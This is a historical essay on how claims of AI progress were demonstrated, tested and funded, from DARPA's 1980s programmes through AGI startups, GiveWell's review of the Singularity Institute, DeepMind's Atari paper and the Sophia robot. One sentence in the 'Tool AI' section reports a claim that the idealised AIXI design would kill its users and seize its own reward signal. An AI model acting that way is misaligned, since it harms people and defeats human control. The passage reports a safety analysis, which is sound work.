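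Unlike most AI forecasts of the 1960s, these promises were exact enough for a sponsor to hold DARPA to them. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the vehicle was to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, and to start avoiding obstacles in 1986. The plan also called for computers to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

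But a dated target does not make a demonstration a test. The contractor, Martin Marietta, gave the vehicle's first public demonstration in May 1985, on a road near Denver where its engineers had been preparing for months. The vehicle covered about a kilometre at roughly walking pace. A second public demonstration, in June 1986, showed that it had improved at following roads. The audience learned that the vehicle could follow this road, but little about how it would do on another. The schedule also gave engineers a reason to put off any idea that would not be ready by the next demonstration. In *Strategic Computing*, their history of the programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) titled one section on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

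In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office responsible for the programme and cut its AI research deeply, because he did not think AI was the next technology to take off. One of the programme's products, a logistics planner called DART, nevertheless went into service in 1991 during the Gulf War. DARPA later stated that DART alone had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI. Officials could not have predicted DART's success from the vehicle's progress along a road in Colorado.

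### Pierce's letter

John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the ALPAC review of machine translation, had already attacked speech recognition research in 1969 in a letter to the field's main acoustics journal, "Whither Speech Recognition?". He compared the research's appeal to sponsors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody gained any clear knowledge from the work.

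Pierce also argued on scientific grounds that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, because people do not hear most of the words in a conversation distinctly but guess them from what they know. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recalls Pierce's example of a noisy train, on which a native speaker can follow talk that a fluent foreigner cannot.

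Researchers at Stanford's AI laboratory drafted a reply that November. They accused Pierce of writing for funders and argued that most of the researchers he mocked were learning much about speech. But they conceded that results were often obscure, because computer science was too new to have settled standards for a good experiment.

Furui records that the letter halted speech recognition research at Bell Labs for some years. The linguist Mark Liberman says the US government funded neither speech recognition nor machine translation from 1975 to 1986, and he attributes this gap to Pierce's two attacks. The dates suggest that the attacks cannot be the whole explanation, since DARPA started a large speech programme in 1971, two years after the letter, and let it end in 1976.

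That programme had numerical targets too, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. Carnegie Mellon's system, Harpy, met them. However, each team had chosen its own subject matter and grammar. Harpy had to choose among about 33 possible next words on average, while a rival system from the company BBN had to choose among nearly 200. BBN's system made far more errors, but nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to its harder task.

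### The common task method

In 1986 Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted speech research on terms that made such comparisons possible. Researchers later called the arrangement the common task method. It worked as follows:

1. The sponsor defined one task for everyone, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud.
2. All the teams received the same recordings and correct transcripts, from which to build their systems.
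3. The government's standards agency, now called NIST, kept back other recordings for the test.
4. On a set date the teams ran their systems on the withheld recordings and returned the output.
5. NIST scored every system with the same formula and reported the results side by side.

For transcription the formula was

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken.

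Suppose someone says "show me the ships that left port on Monday morning" and the system prints "show the ships that left the port on Sunday morning". It has dropped "me", added "the" and replaced "Monday" with "Sunday", which makes three errors in ten spoken words, or 30%. The formula counts all three equally, although only the wrong day changes the meaning of the request. It is a crude measure of understanding, but the teams could not dispute it after seeing their scores.

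Liberman thinks no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. A sponsor who remembered Pierce's charge of "glamour and deceit" no longer had to trust a researcher's account, or even understand how the system worked. The research team controlled neither the test sentences nor the scoring, so a system that could not recognise speech was very unlikely to score well. Because the tests were repeated, officials could also show their superiors a chart of error rates falling year by year when they asked for more money.

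Many researchers disliked it at first. Liberman says they felt they were back in first grade, "told exactly what to do" and then tested over and over. But those who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon scoring their own systems every hour, because the shared data let them find out at once whether a change had helped. Some groups joined without funding because they wanted the data and the chance to compare their results with others'. McDermott had asked researchers to be more honest about failure. Wayne's rules exposed failures without relying on that honesty, because each group's results appeared in a table next to everyone else's.

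### Three public contests

Between 1991 and 2005, prize contests and a famous chess match tested machines in public. These tests differed greatly in how much a good result could prove.

The Loebner Prize had the most ambitious aim. Hugh Loebner, a businessman, offered $100,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and a small annual award for the most humanlike entry. The contest was a version of the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. At the first contest, in Boston in November 1991, the organisers restricted each conversation to one topic. Joseph Weintraub entered a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", so irrelevant answers could pass for wit. Five of the ten judges mistook it for a human. Three judges mistook a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a machine, one of them reasoning that no person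 would know so much about him.

Loebner's contest had outside judges and a fixed rule, but it measured how well a program could fool strangers in a short chat. Pierce had written in his 1969 letter that a program that understands nothing can fool some people some of the time. Later contests dropped the topic restriction, and entrants still did well by joking, evading questions and changing the subject. The contest stopped after 2019 without anyone having won the main prize.

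Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had a much narrower task. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. A chess match is hard to stage-manage because the opponent tries to steer the game towards positions that the machine will handle badly. However, IBM's engineers could adjust the program between games, and Kasparov had not been able to study its recent play. He suspected that a person had intervened in the second game and asked for the computer's records, which IBM later published. No evidence of intervention has emerged. IBM retired the machine without another match.

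Six games are too few to show which player was better. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. But a program that averaged only a quarter of the points against Kasparov would win such a match less than 2% of the time, on a similar calculation. The result was therefore good evidence that Deep Blue played at about the champion's level, but no evidence that it could do anything else. It could not have played draughts, for example. Mitchell notes that people still hailed the result as the first step of an AI revolution. Drew McDermott defended the machine in the New York Times that week. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. The comparison is fair as far as chess goes.

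In its Grand Challenges, DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles, under different rules from those of the 1980s. Any American team could enter a vehicle in a race across the Mojave Desert, but it had to run without a driver or remote control. DARPA chose the route and disclosed it only two hours before the start.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million |
| Course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
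| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 |
| Best result | Just over 7 miles (Carnegie Mellon) | Whole course in 6 hours 54 minutes (Stanford) |
| Finishers | None | Five, one of them outside the ten-hour limit |

In 2005 all but one of the finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. Five vehicles from four organisations finished (two were Carnegie Mellon's), which made luck a poor explanation. The public failure in 2004 also made the success more convincing, because it showed that DARPA had not set a course that any competent team could complete. Still, the organisers had closed the route to ordinary traffic, and the vehicles did not have to deal with pedestrians or junctions. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in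 part of the Phoenix area.

### What a falling error rate leaves out

The contest among these that aimed at general intelligence produced the weakest evidence, and those with clear results tested one ability each. The common task method has the same limitation, because error rates are comparable across teams and years only if the task stays fixed, and a team that wants a better score will fit its system to that task. By the late 1990s shops were selling dictation software for home computers. Pierce had been right that people rely on knowledge to recognise speech, but programs could recognise much of it using statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow each other. These programs were useful even though they lacked the native speaker's intelligence that he had thought a general system would need.

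Frequent scoring also favours small improvements to methods that already work. Several groups built speech recognisers with neural networks around 1990, but the established statistical method remained dominant for another twenty years, until larger networks overtook it. Slow computers and scarce data were probably the main reasons, but a team tested every six months also had a strong incentive to stay with the method that scored best at the time. Some AGI researchers later argued that narrow tests miss the kind of progress they cared about.

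Separate scores, taken together, also do not measure generality. One laboratory could have led the rankings in speech, translation and chess with three programs that shared nothing, and its results would have looked the same as those of a single program that had learned all three. A tester can distinguish the two cases only by giving one system a task that its makers did not know about when they built it. Researchers at Stanford tried this on a small scale in 2005 with the first General Game Playing competition. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game at the start of play and had to work out how to win. The programmers could not build in a strategy for a particular game, as Deep Blue's engineers had for chess. They did know, however, that every task would be a game with complete and exact rules.

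## 1998 to 2012: AGI projects seeking volunteers, donors and investors

Sponsors of speech recognition could use common tests to check progress without trusting anyone's account of it. The few researchers who still wanted to build a general intelligence had no such test, and most had very little to show. They worked outside the large laboratories and raised money from relatives, newspaper readers, mailing-list members and the occasional venture fund. From about 2002, some of them called their goal "artificial general intelligence" to distinguish it from the narrow AI that most of the field worked on.

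### Webmind

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who later worked on the robot Sophia, started Webmind with five others to build and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. A week after the company closed, his *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) gave a candid account of how it had raised its money.

The first funds came from a co-founder's family in early 1998 and covered a few months. The founders then planned to support themselves by using parts of the unfinished program to predict financial markets from the news. They had trouble interesting venture funds. Then a Wall Street Journal columnist wrote about them, and wealthy readers sent enough money for about another six months, mostly because of the article.

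A small Chicago venture firm invested next. One of its partners raised more money by calling Webmind "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". The partner's pitch was that backers would be extremely rich if the company succeeded, and could say they had been in on a really interesting swindle if it failed. The pitch didn't depend on the company being likely to succeed, because investors would have a story to tell either way. Goertzel thought that a few backers understood the project and that the rest invested because the team looked clever and it was the middle of the internet bubble.

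The AI Engine was a large collection of small software agents for tasks such as reasoning, language and learning, which were supposed to find patterns in one another and create new agents. The team meant to raise it like a baby in a simple simulated world of files and directories. Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first in which all the parts ran together. It had hundreds of interacting settings to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly to be taught. The company never got as far as demonstrating the central claim about the design, that it could grow up by learning.

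Webmind also had simpler products, but they sold badly. Goertzel found it nearly impossible to convince anyone that the market predictor worked, because buyers had met too many frauds and clever people who were fooling themselves. Their doubt was reasonable, since among a thousand people who guess at random whether the market will rise or fall, about one will be right ten times in a row.

Webmind had about 130 staff at one point. When technology shares collapsed, its customers stopped buying, a foreign media company pulled out after eight months of negotiation, and much of the next funding round fell through because of a scandal involving one investor. The company closed on 2 April 2001.

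Goertzel considered the thinking machine three-quarters finished, and compared it to the first rocket, needing only its nosecone when investors lose interest. But rocket engineers know from physics what the missing part has to do. Nobody knew what a complete mind required, so nobody could say what fraction of one Webmind had built. By Goertzel's own account, the team had already believed it was almost there in 1999 and again in 2000. Still, the closure is not much evidence against the design, because the program was improving throughout, and investors had funded the company during the boom and stopped when the boom ended.

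### Appeals on mailing lists

After the crash, much of the discussion about who deserved support took place on mailing lists, where anyone could ask difficult questions. In January 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had recently co-founded a charity called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, announced that he had worked out how to build AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. According to *What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked where he had written this up and where she could find the development, funding and staffing plans.

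In November 2002, the institute was looking for someone to support a research fellowship. Yudkowsky argued that the strength of his approach was the theory, set out in a long paper, and that readers would either understand it or not. If they did, it did not matter who had written it. In *The nature of academia*, Paatsch (2002) agreed about the theory but pointed out that an official who does not understand a proposal looks at the applicant's degrees, for reassurance that he will not look foolish when he passes it to his superiors. Boyle's contemporaries had relied on a witness's rank for a similar reason. Yudkowsky had no degree, so he had to rely on the paper alone to persuade people, and only a few specialists could judge it.

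Goertzel's next project, Novamente, made the most precise appeal of these years. In December 2004 its nonprofit arm asked for $80,000 to reach "milestone M10" by the end of 2005. Goertzel (2004) relayed the announcement in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, which described M10 as a Novamente system controlling a body in a simulated world, where it would interact with objects and other agents physically and through language. The project also sought programmers, paid or unpaid.

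A donor therefore knew the sum, the date and roughly what should exist at the end, which is more than Simon had offered in the 1960s. But the milestone did not specify what would count as success. A character that obeys "fetch the ball" and one that can discuss the ball both interact in language, but only the second would have been much evidence of general intelligence. Goertzel was open that he wanted Novamente to do something exciting enough to make serious research money easy to raise. It relied on narrow consulting work for income, which he thought was no way to build a thinking machine.

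In July 2007 a contributor to the AGI mailing list argued that the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI, might have its midpoint as early as 2009, and that 2012 was a ridiculously pessimistic guess. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, had asked when the list could expect a demo, and the contributor replied, "Six months after I somehow obtain 10 megabucks." The contributor also estimated that a laboratory with about $50,000 of cameras and simple robots would be enough to enter the race, but admitted failing to deliver the operating system the project was supposed to run on. The reply about the demo was partly a joke, but it offered sceptics no cheaper way to check anything before paying.

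### Who should carry the research risk

That November, list members debated whether such a step was possible. Richard Loosemore, a researcher with his own AGI design, argued that it was not, because intelligence depends so sensitively on the details of a system that nobody can predict from the parts how the whole will behave. He thought no project could remove that uncertainty in advance, so none could build a feasible prototype until the research was done. Venture capitalists would therefore never get AGI if they kept insisting on proven technology. Loosemore added that investors had often accepted less than full proof, especially during the internet boom, and that his own approach reduced the risk as far as anyone could.

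J. Andrew Rogers answered that founders have to prove their viability to everyone else. "You don't have to look viable to yourself," he wrote. He said angel investors can accept terrible odds because they invest their own money, while venture funds invest other people's money and those people can sue a fund that skips its checks. Rogers also saw little benefit in easy money, because an investor with poor judgement can go on to exercise it over the company's direction.

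Arithmetic partly explains the difference. Suppose an investment has one chance in 100 of returning 500 times the stake. On average, it returns five times the stake. But a fund that made 20 independent investments like this would have about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of losing everything, while a rich person who staked a small part of a fortune could easily bear the loss.

Rogers dismissed the claim that no prototype is feasible as little more than intuition. He said that anyone who understood the problem well enough to establish that claim could build the AGI. This goes too far, because a person can know, without knowing the combination, that nine correct digits will not open a ten-digit lock. But that person has seen how such locks work, whereas Loosemore had no comparable evidence that an incomplete AGI would show no sign of intelligence.

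Rogers's most useful suggestion was a way around the dispute. Someone with the skill to create AGI should be able to solve another important problem in computer science, and could use the money and reputation from that to fund the AGI work. This would show, without a prototype, that the designer was unusually able, though not that the design was right.

Loosemore turned out to be partly right about what venture funds would do. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 to build AGI, raised venture money before it had a product, and such companies later raised much larger sums.

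### OpenCog's code and its roadmap

In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues began to release a cleaned-up version of Novamente's software as OpenCog, an open-source project that anyone could download and improve. In 2010 he published a budget for finishing it. A team of 33 people at about $130,000 each would cost $4.3 million a year, or $5 million with computers and an office. He expected the project to produce an "AGI toddler", a system with something like a small child's understanding, after five years and $25 million, though he said it might take anywhere from three to eight years. About 40% of the design had been built by then, and Novamente's customers had largely determined which parts.

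Goertzel had talked to people who respected the project and could afford to fund it, but they were not confident that it would succeed. He thought an expert at the local university would probably tell them that AGI was centuries away, and that no investor would read his 900-page book. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, but could not build one without funding. Requiring a working system before offering support favours projects that already have money.

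Outsiders can check a project's open code, provided they can get it to run. In *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, Kruel asked Goertzel where he would give $100,000, and Goertzel answered "OpenCog". In the discussion that followed on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, a commenter called Louie said he had tried to contribute and found huge components missing. He said Novamente was keeping them proprietary, so outsiders could not compile the program or do anything with it. OpenCog's developers called this spurious. They said they had released all the major features, the system needed no proprietary additions, and nobody remembered Louie asking for help.

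Louie then explained that he had downloaded the code in November 2009, when comments in it stated that Novamente had not yet released some pieces, and he accepted that things might have improved since. The developers said that they received many messages from people who could not compile the program. Both sides may well have been describing what they had seen. Anyone who doubted them could try the current version, which was not possible with Webmind. A successful build would show that the software existed and ran, but not whether it was on the way to general intelligence.

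The same discussion turned to OpenCog's roadmap, which listed "2019-2021: Full-On Human Level AGI." One commenter called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. A developer pointed to papers containing intuitive arguments, some mathematics and some experimental results, but said they did not amount to a proof. He thought the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and, with adequate funding, was unlikely to take more than about 20 years.

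In 2014, Goertzel and Yu's *From here to AGI* described complex architectures of this type in general as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". The roadmap's date passed without a human-level OpenCog. Goertzel had explained such delays well beforehand, saying that all his forecasts assumed adequate funding, which had not come. In a Christmas message to the AGI list, he compared himself with Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s and died in 1871 without completing it. Babbage's design was sound, but he lacked money and suitable parts and quarrelled with his engineer, so an observer could not have judged the idea by his missed dates.

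This is correct but incomplete. A shortage of money delays good and bad designs alike, so the delay tells us little about whether a design would have worked. But people remember Babbage because others later built computers and proved him right, and they have forgotten most of the inventors whose unfinished machines would never have worked. Nobody paid the $25 million, so Goertzel's forecast went untested. There is some evidence against it, though, and money was probably not the only thing missing. At its height, Webmind employed 45 people on AI research without getting a system it could teach, and OpenCog's developers were rewriting the framework almost from scratch around the time the roadmap ended.

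### Ten components

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, gave the most careful argument of the period for why a good project might have nothing impressive to show. They had noticed that every proposed test of partial progress divided AGI researchers. Some thought that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass it, and others thought that a narrow program could be rigged to pass. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that this was a fact about intelligence and would not go away with a cleverer test. Their argument runs as follows:

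1. Some properties of a complex system depend sensitively on exactly how someone builds it. They call such properties "tricky".
2. Human-level intelligence needs several components that help one another, which they call cognitive synergy. Imagine a design with 10 critical components. All 10 together give human-level AGI, 8 give a badly impaired system, and 6 or 7 may give one that can hardly do anything.
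3. A component that must cooperate with nine others is harder to build and more complicated than one that works alone. So for any given task, some program simpler than any six of the components will do the task better than those six.
4. It follows that a narrow program will beat a partly built AGI on any test of partial progress.

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". They suggested that two thirds of an AGI might be about as useful as two thirds of a brain. They wrote that they had proved nothing and would be delighted to have a good test, not least to convince funders.

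If the premises hold, a half-finished system should produce weak results whether or not its design is sound. A funder who gave the project a 2% chance of success before seeing those results should therefore still give it about 2% afterwards. Under this argument, weak results don't count against the project, but they also give no reason to think it will succeed. The developers of any failing project could make the same argument indefinitely, because they decide how many components are still missing.

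The argument also depends mostly on its third step, and the main support for that step was the experience of building OpenCog, where fitting a process to work with the others took more effort than building it to work alone. That may not be true of intelligence in general. The brain does not fit the argument easily, because it evolved through a long series of simpler brains, every one of which had to be useful. Children who lose half the brain to surgery for severe epilepsy also often learn to talk and go to school.

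Large language models provide a better test, because people built them and measured them at every stage. They could draft text, translate and complete computer code long before anyone could plausibly call them general, and they improved gradually across many tasks. That contradicts the picture of a system that can hardly do anything until the last parts are in place. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, usually scored below the best specialised systems on any one benchmark, but no earlier program could attempt so many of them. Goertzel and Wigmore were therefore right that a comparison on one task can mislead, but it does not follow that partial progress is invisible.

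### Tests the AGI researchers proposed

People suggested many tests for AGI. The best known is the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a house it has never seen. In a 2012 roadmap in AI Magazine, Adams, Arel and colleagues proposed seven scenarios as milestones toward AGI. The table lists some of the tests that Goertzel and Wigmore and their readers discussed, with a possible shortcut for each.

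| Test | What the system has to do | How a narrow program might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Enter an average American house, find the machine and the coffee, and work out the buttons | Its makers prepare it for common kitchens and coffee machines |
| Story understanding | Read or watch a story and answer questions about it | It picks up clues from the wording of the questions |
| Video games | Learn any game from experience, with or without instructions | Its learning method works for games and little else |
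| Hutter Prize | Compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia text as far as possible | Its makers fine-tune an existing compression program |

The worry about games was justified. By 2015 a DeepMind program had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, but it had to train separately for each game and could do nothing else.

Josh Jordan, a reader of the post, asked why the Hutter Prize was not already a test that nobody could game. The prize rewards compression, which measures how well a program predicts text. If a program gives the next word a probability p, it needs about −log₂(p) bits to store that word, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. More knowledge of language and the world improves the predictions and shrinks the file. Goertzel replied that small gains would come from tweaking existing methods, that huge gains would need something like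 a mind, and that there might be no measurable path between them. Jordan had the better idea, because as language models trained to predict text got better at prediction, they also got better at a wide range of other tasks.

Russell Wallace proposed testing for general intelligence with a compound test of many different tasks, because one test reveals little about what else a system can do. Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate the tasks. Goertzel objected that somebody still has to decide how much each kind of task counts. For example, if one system scores 90 on language and 30 on games, and another scores 50 and 80, the second has the higher average when the two count equally (65 to 60). The first has the higher average when language counts double (70 to 60). Goertzel also denied that human intelligence tests solve the problem. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have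 many other useful abilities, but the programs that were good at analogies could do nothing else useful.

Loosemore wanted to see how a system had acquired its skills. A claim that a machine had passed the coffee test would interest him only if the machine had a record of learning simpler things first. This would rule out a robot programmed specifically to make coffee. Goertzel answered that a cheat could program the final skill first and have the system reveal it gradually. An audience would not catch this, though an inspector with access to the code and training records might.

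Under questioning, Goertzel accepted that one kind of test had promise, in which competitors faced a wide variety of quite different tasks that they did not know about in advance. Such a test would be a broader version of the 2005 General Game Playing contest. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on it until they reached some critical level of completeness, and would then improve suddenly. This prediction was more useful than his original argument because it meant that repeated failure would count against a project, at least once its developers declared the system complete.

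### A charity evaluator looks at the Singularity Institute

By 2012 the Singularity Institute was asking for money on different grounds. It argued that an AGI built without extreme care would probably wipe out humanity, and it wanted to develop the theory needed to make the first AGI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would fit with human values. Because it believed an AGI could kill everyone, it had a stronger reason to refuse a demonstration than any other group in this period.

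GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, kept receiving requests to look at the institute. In a 2011 exchange (GiveWell, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, said that the current value of safety tools was hard to assess because nobody knew when they would be needed. Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell with a colleague, replied that this was exactly his issue.

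In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He disputed its reasoning about AI, especially its assumption that an AGI would act on its own goals rather than answer questions as a tool. But much of the essay was about the institute's people and organisation. Donors to a charity that distributes bed nets can look at how well bed nets have worked before, but the institute was attempting something nobody had done, so its donors had to judge whether this group was likely to be good at it.

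Karnofsky thought that, with so much at stake, a well-argued case would have won more impressive endorsements. The two famous supporters people mentioned to him, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly agreed with the institute's specific views. Its staff seemed to regard themselves as unusually rational, but he knew of no achievements that supported this. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but thought they did not prove Yudkowsky rational, just as writing good essays about basketball does not prove that someone can play. He also cited the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

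His main concern was feedback. He argued that complex plans usually fail when the planners get no sign along the way that they are wrong. The institute had set few measurable goals apart from items such as a new website and more papers. He suggested that it develop a harmless innovation whose value outsiders could recognise, preferably one that people would pay for. Rogers had given Loosemore much the same advice. Neither man was asking to see an AGI, so replying that an early demonstration is impossible or unsafe did not address what they had suggested.

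Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the future of humanity was at stake. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures did too. The same argument would justify donating to any group that named a large enough disaster.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since the previous November, agreed that its arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality. He had already told Karnofsky's readers that the institute had lacked a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, and that when he telephoned its advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He did not blame these failings on a lack of money.

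Muehlhauser resisted the criticism about feedback. He argued that commercial products would mostly distract the institute from its work, and that a group making forecasts about the next 30 years cannot quickly find out whether it is right. He then weakened his case by citing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which worked on similar questions and had many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards, so slow feedback on forecasts evidently did not prevent a group from earning outside recognition. His better argument for funding the institute was that it was improving quickly. He thought reforming it would be easier than starting again, since it had already gathered donors and experience in an odd and difficult field.

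*Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) is about tool AI, but it also partly answers the question of ability. Yudkowsky argued that the world needs specialists who can look at the mathematics of an AI design and see what it would really do. His example was AIXI, an idealised design by the researcher Marcus Hutter. After discussions with the institute, Hutter had come to realise that AIXI would kill its users and take over its own reward signal. Yudkowsky offered to find the flaw in any other design that its proposer had made precise enough, and to explain it to a neutral judge. This claim of skill could be tested without building anything dangerous. However, one success with a willing designer was weak evidence, and Yudkowsky left Karnofsky's complaints about track record to Muehlhauser.

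The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and put more of its effort into technical papers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker led by Karnofsky that grew out of GiveWell, gave it $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy made the second grant partly because a machine-learning researcher outside the institute had reviewed one of those papers very favourably.

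## 2013 to 2024: staged and filmed demonstrations

### Atari games and CAPTCHAs

DeepMind, a London AGI startup, published its first widely noticed result in December 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, from only the screen image and the score.

A neural network received the last four screen images as input and estimated, for each possible action, how many points would follow. The program played, stored what happened, and kept adjusting the network on random samples of this experience so that its estimates came closer to satisfying

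Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The program began by acting at random and had no built-in definition of a ball or a paddle.

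Mnih and colleagues compared its average scores with those of an expert human player after about two hours on each game.

| Game | Random play | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

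The program beat the expert on three games and lost heavily on three others, which Mnih and colleagues thought required longer-term strategy. They described its result on Beam Rider as "close to human performance", which is a generous description of 55% of the expert's score. But they reported the bad results alongside the good ones. The games came from a benchmark that other researchers had released, with published scores for rival methods, and Mnih and colleagues wrote that these seven were the games they had attempted so far, so they had little room to pick games that suited the program. They also disclosed the only setting they had changed for a single game, which they changed because the program had been skipping frames at an interval that made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible.

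The machine had more practice time than the person it was compared with, since 10 million frames is at least 46 hours of play at normal speed. DeepMind had shown that one method could learn each of the seven games, but it had not shown a single player that could handle them all.

Outsiders could examine the result because the benchmark and the method were public. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) got competitive scores from much simpler programs without a deep network by copying some assumptions implicit in the network's structure, such as that an object means the same thing wherever it appears on the screen. Deep learning was therefore less essential to playing Atari than it had seemed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of the field, overstates the 2013 result. It credits the program with human-level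 play on six games, but six was the number on which it had beaten earlier programs.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $500 million, according to reports cited in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) noted that DeepMind had around 50 employees and no commercial product, and treated the Atari paper as an indication of its progress. Even at the lower price, Google paid about $8 million per employee. Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014) relays a report that Google made the deal largely to acquire talent. If so, the paper mattered mainly as evidence about the people who wrote it, the kind of evidence J. Andrew Rogers had recommended to AGI founders in 2007.

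Vicarious, a San Francisco startup that also wanted to build general intelligence, issued a press release and a video two months before the Atari paper. Vicarious (2013) said its software could reliably solve modern CAPTCHAs, the distorted words websites use to keep out automated programs. The company described this as passing a first Turing test and gave success rates of "up to 90%".

It was unclear whether the 90% referred to whole CAPTCHAs or to single characters. Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* reported the founders' claim that the software solved 90% of CAPTCHAs on average. But according to a caption in The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013), the accuracies in the company's chart were per character. A program that reads 90% of characters correctly gets about 48% of seven-character strings entirely right (0.9^7). Both rates exceed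 1%, the usual standard for breaking a CAPTCHA, which is low because an automated program can try again.

Yann LeCun, a leading neural network researcher at New York University, called the announcement a textbook case of AI hype. He argued that anyone can claim success on their own data set. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, he pointed out that other groups had published impressive vision results on benchmarks that allowed comparison. A reporter for the journal Science then tested the software by sending the founders CAPTCHAs from the internet during a Skype call, as Gizmodo's *Tech company claims “major breakthrough” in developing AI* recounts. The software solved one from PayPal immediately but failed on two others, one in Cyrillic letters and one on a chessboard pattern. Three CAPTCHAs, two of them unusual, were too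 few to establish a success rate, but the failures meant that the claim of solving CAPTCHAs "reliably" needed qualification.

Vicarious did not publish its method until 2017, in Science. According to Inside Science, the software solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, compared with 87.4% for people, and needed far less training data than rival systems. The method was a real scientific contribution, but outsiders could not have assessed it from the press release. Vicarious had $15 million in venture funding before the announcement and raised another $40 million a few months after it, years before the paper appeared. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022, reportedly for about $100 million, and some of its researchers joined DeepMind.

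### Sophia

Ben Goertzel had wanted a Sputnik-like demonstration for OpenCog. The nearest he came was Sophia, a robot with a lifelike rubber face made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong, where he was chief scientist. In 2017 Sophia appeared on American television and at the United Nations, and that October Saudi Arabia announced that it was granting the robot citizenship.

Sophia made eye contact, changed expression and answered questions, but most of its audience did not know where the words came from. Goertzel told the technology site The Verge that November that Sophia ran on different software on different occasions. It recited a script for speeches and usually worked as a chatbot in conversation, recognising something in a question and choosing from prepared answers. The company used OpenCog only in some experiments.

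He said plainly that none of this was AGI. He defended the performances by saying that getting vision, speech and facial movement to work together in a live robot was difficult engineering. He also argued that a smiling robot face would give people who could not follow an account of his logic engine the feeling that AGI might be near. He expected AGI within five to ten years, so he thought believing it was already here was a smaller error than believing it would never come.

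In January 2018 LeCun responded to the website Tech Insider's interview with Sophia. He called it "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and accused the site of complicity in a scam. His description of the performance was fair, and Goertzel had conceded most of the facts. They disagreed mainly over whether it is acceptable to let an audience form a false belief about a machine if that belief makes their expectations of the future more accurate. Goertzel's argument works only if his forecast is right, and Sophia's audience had no independent reason to accept the forecast. His admissions also reached far fewer people than Sophia's television appearances did.

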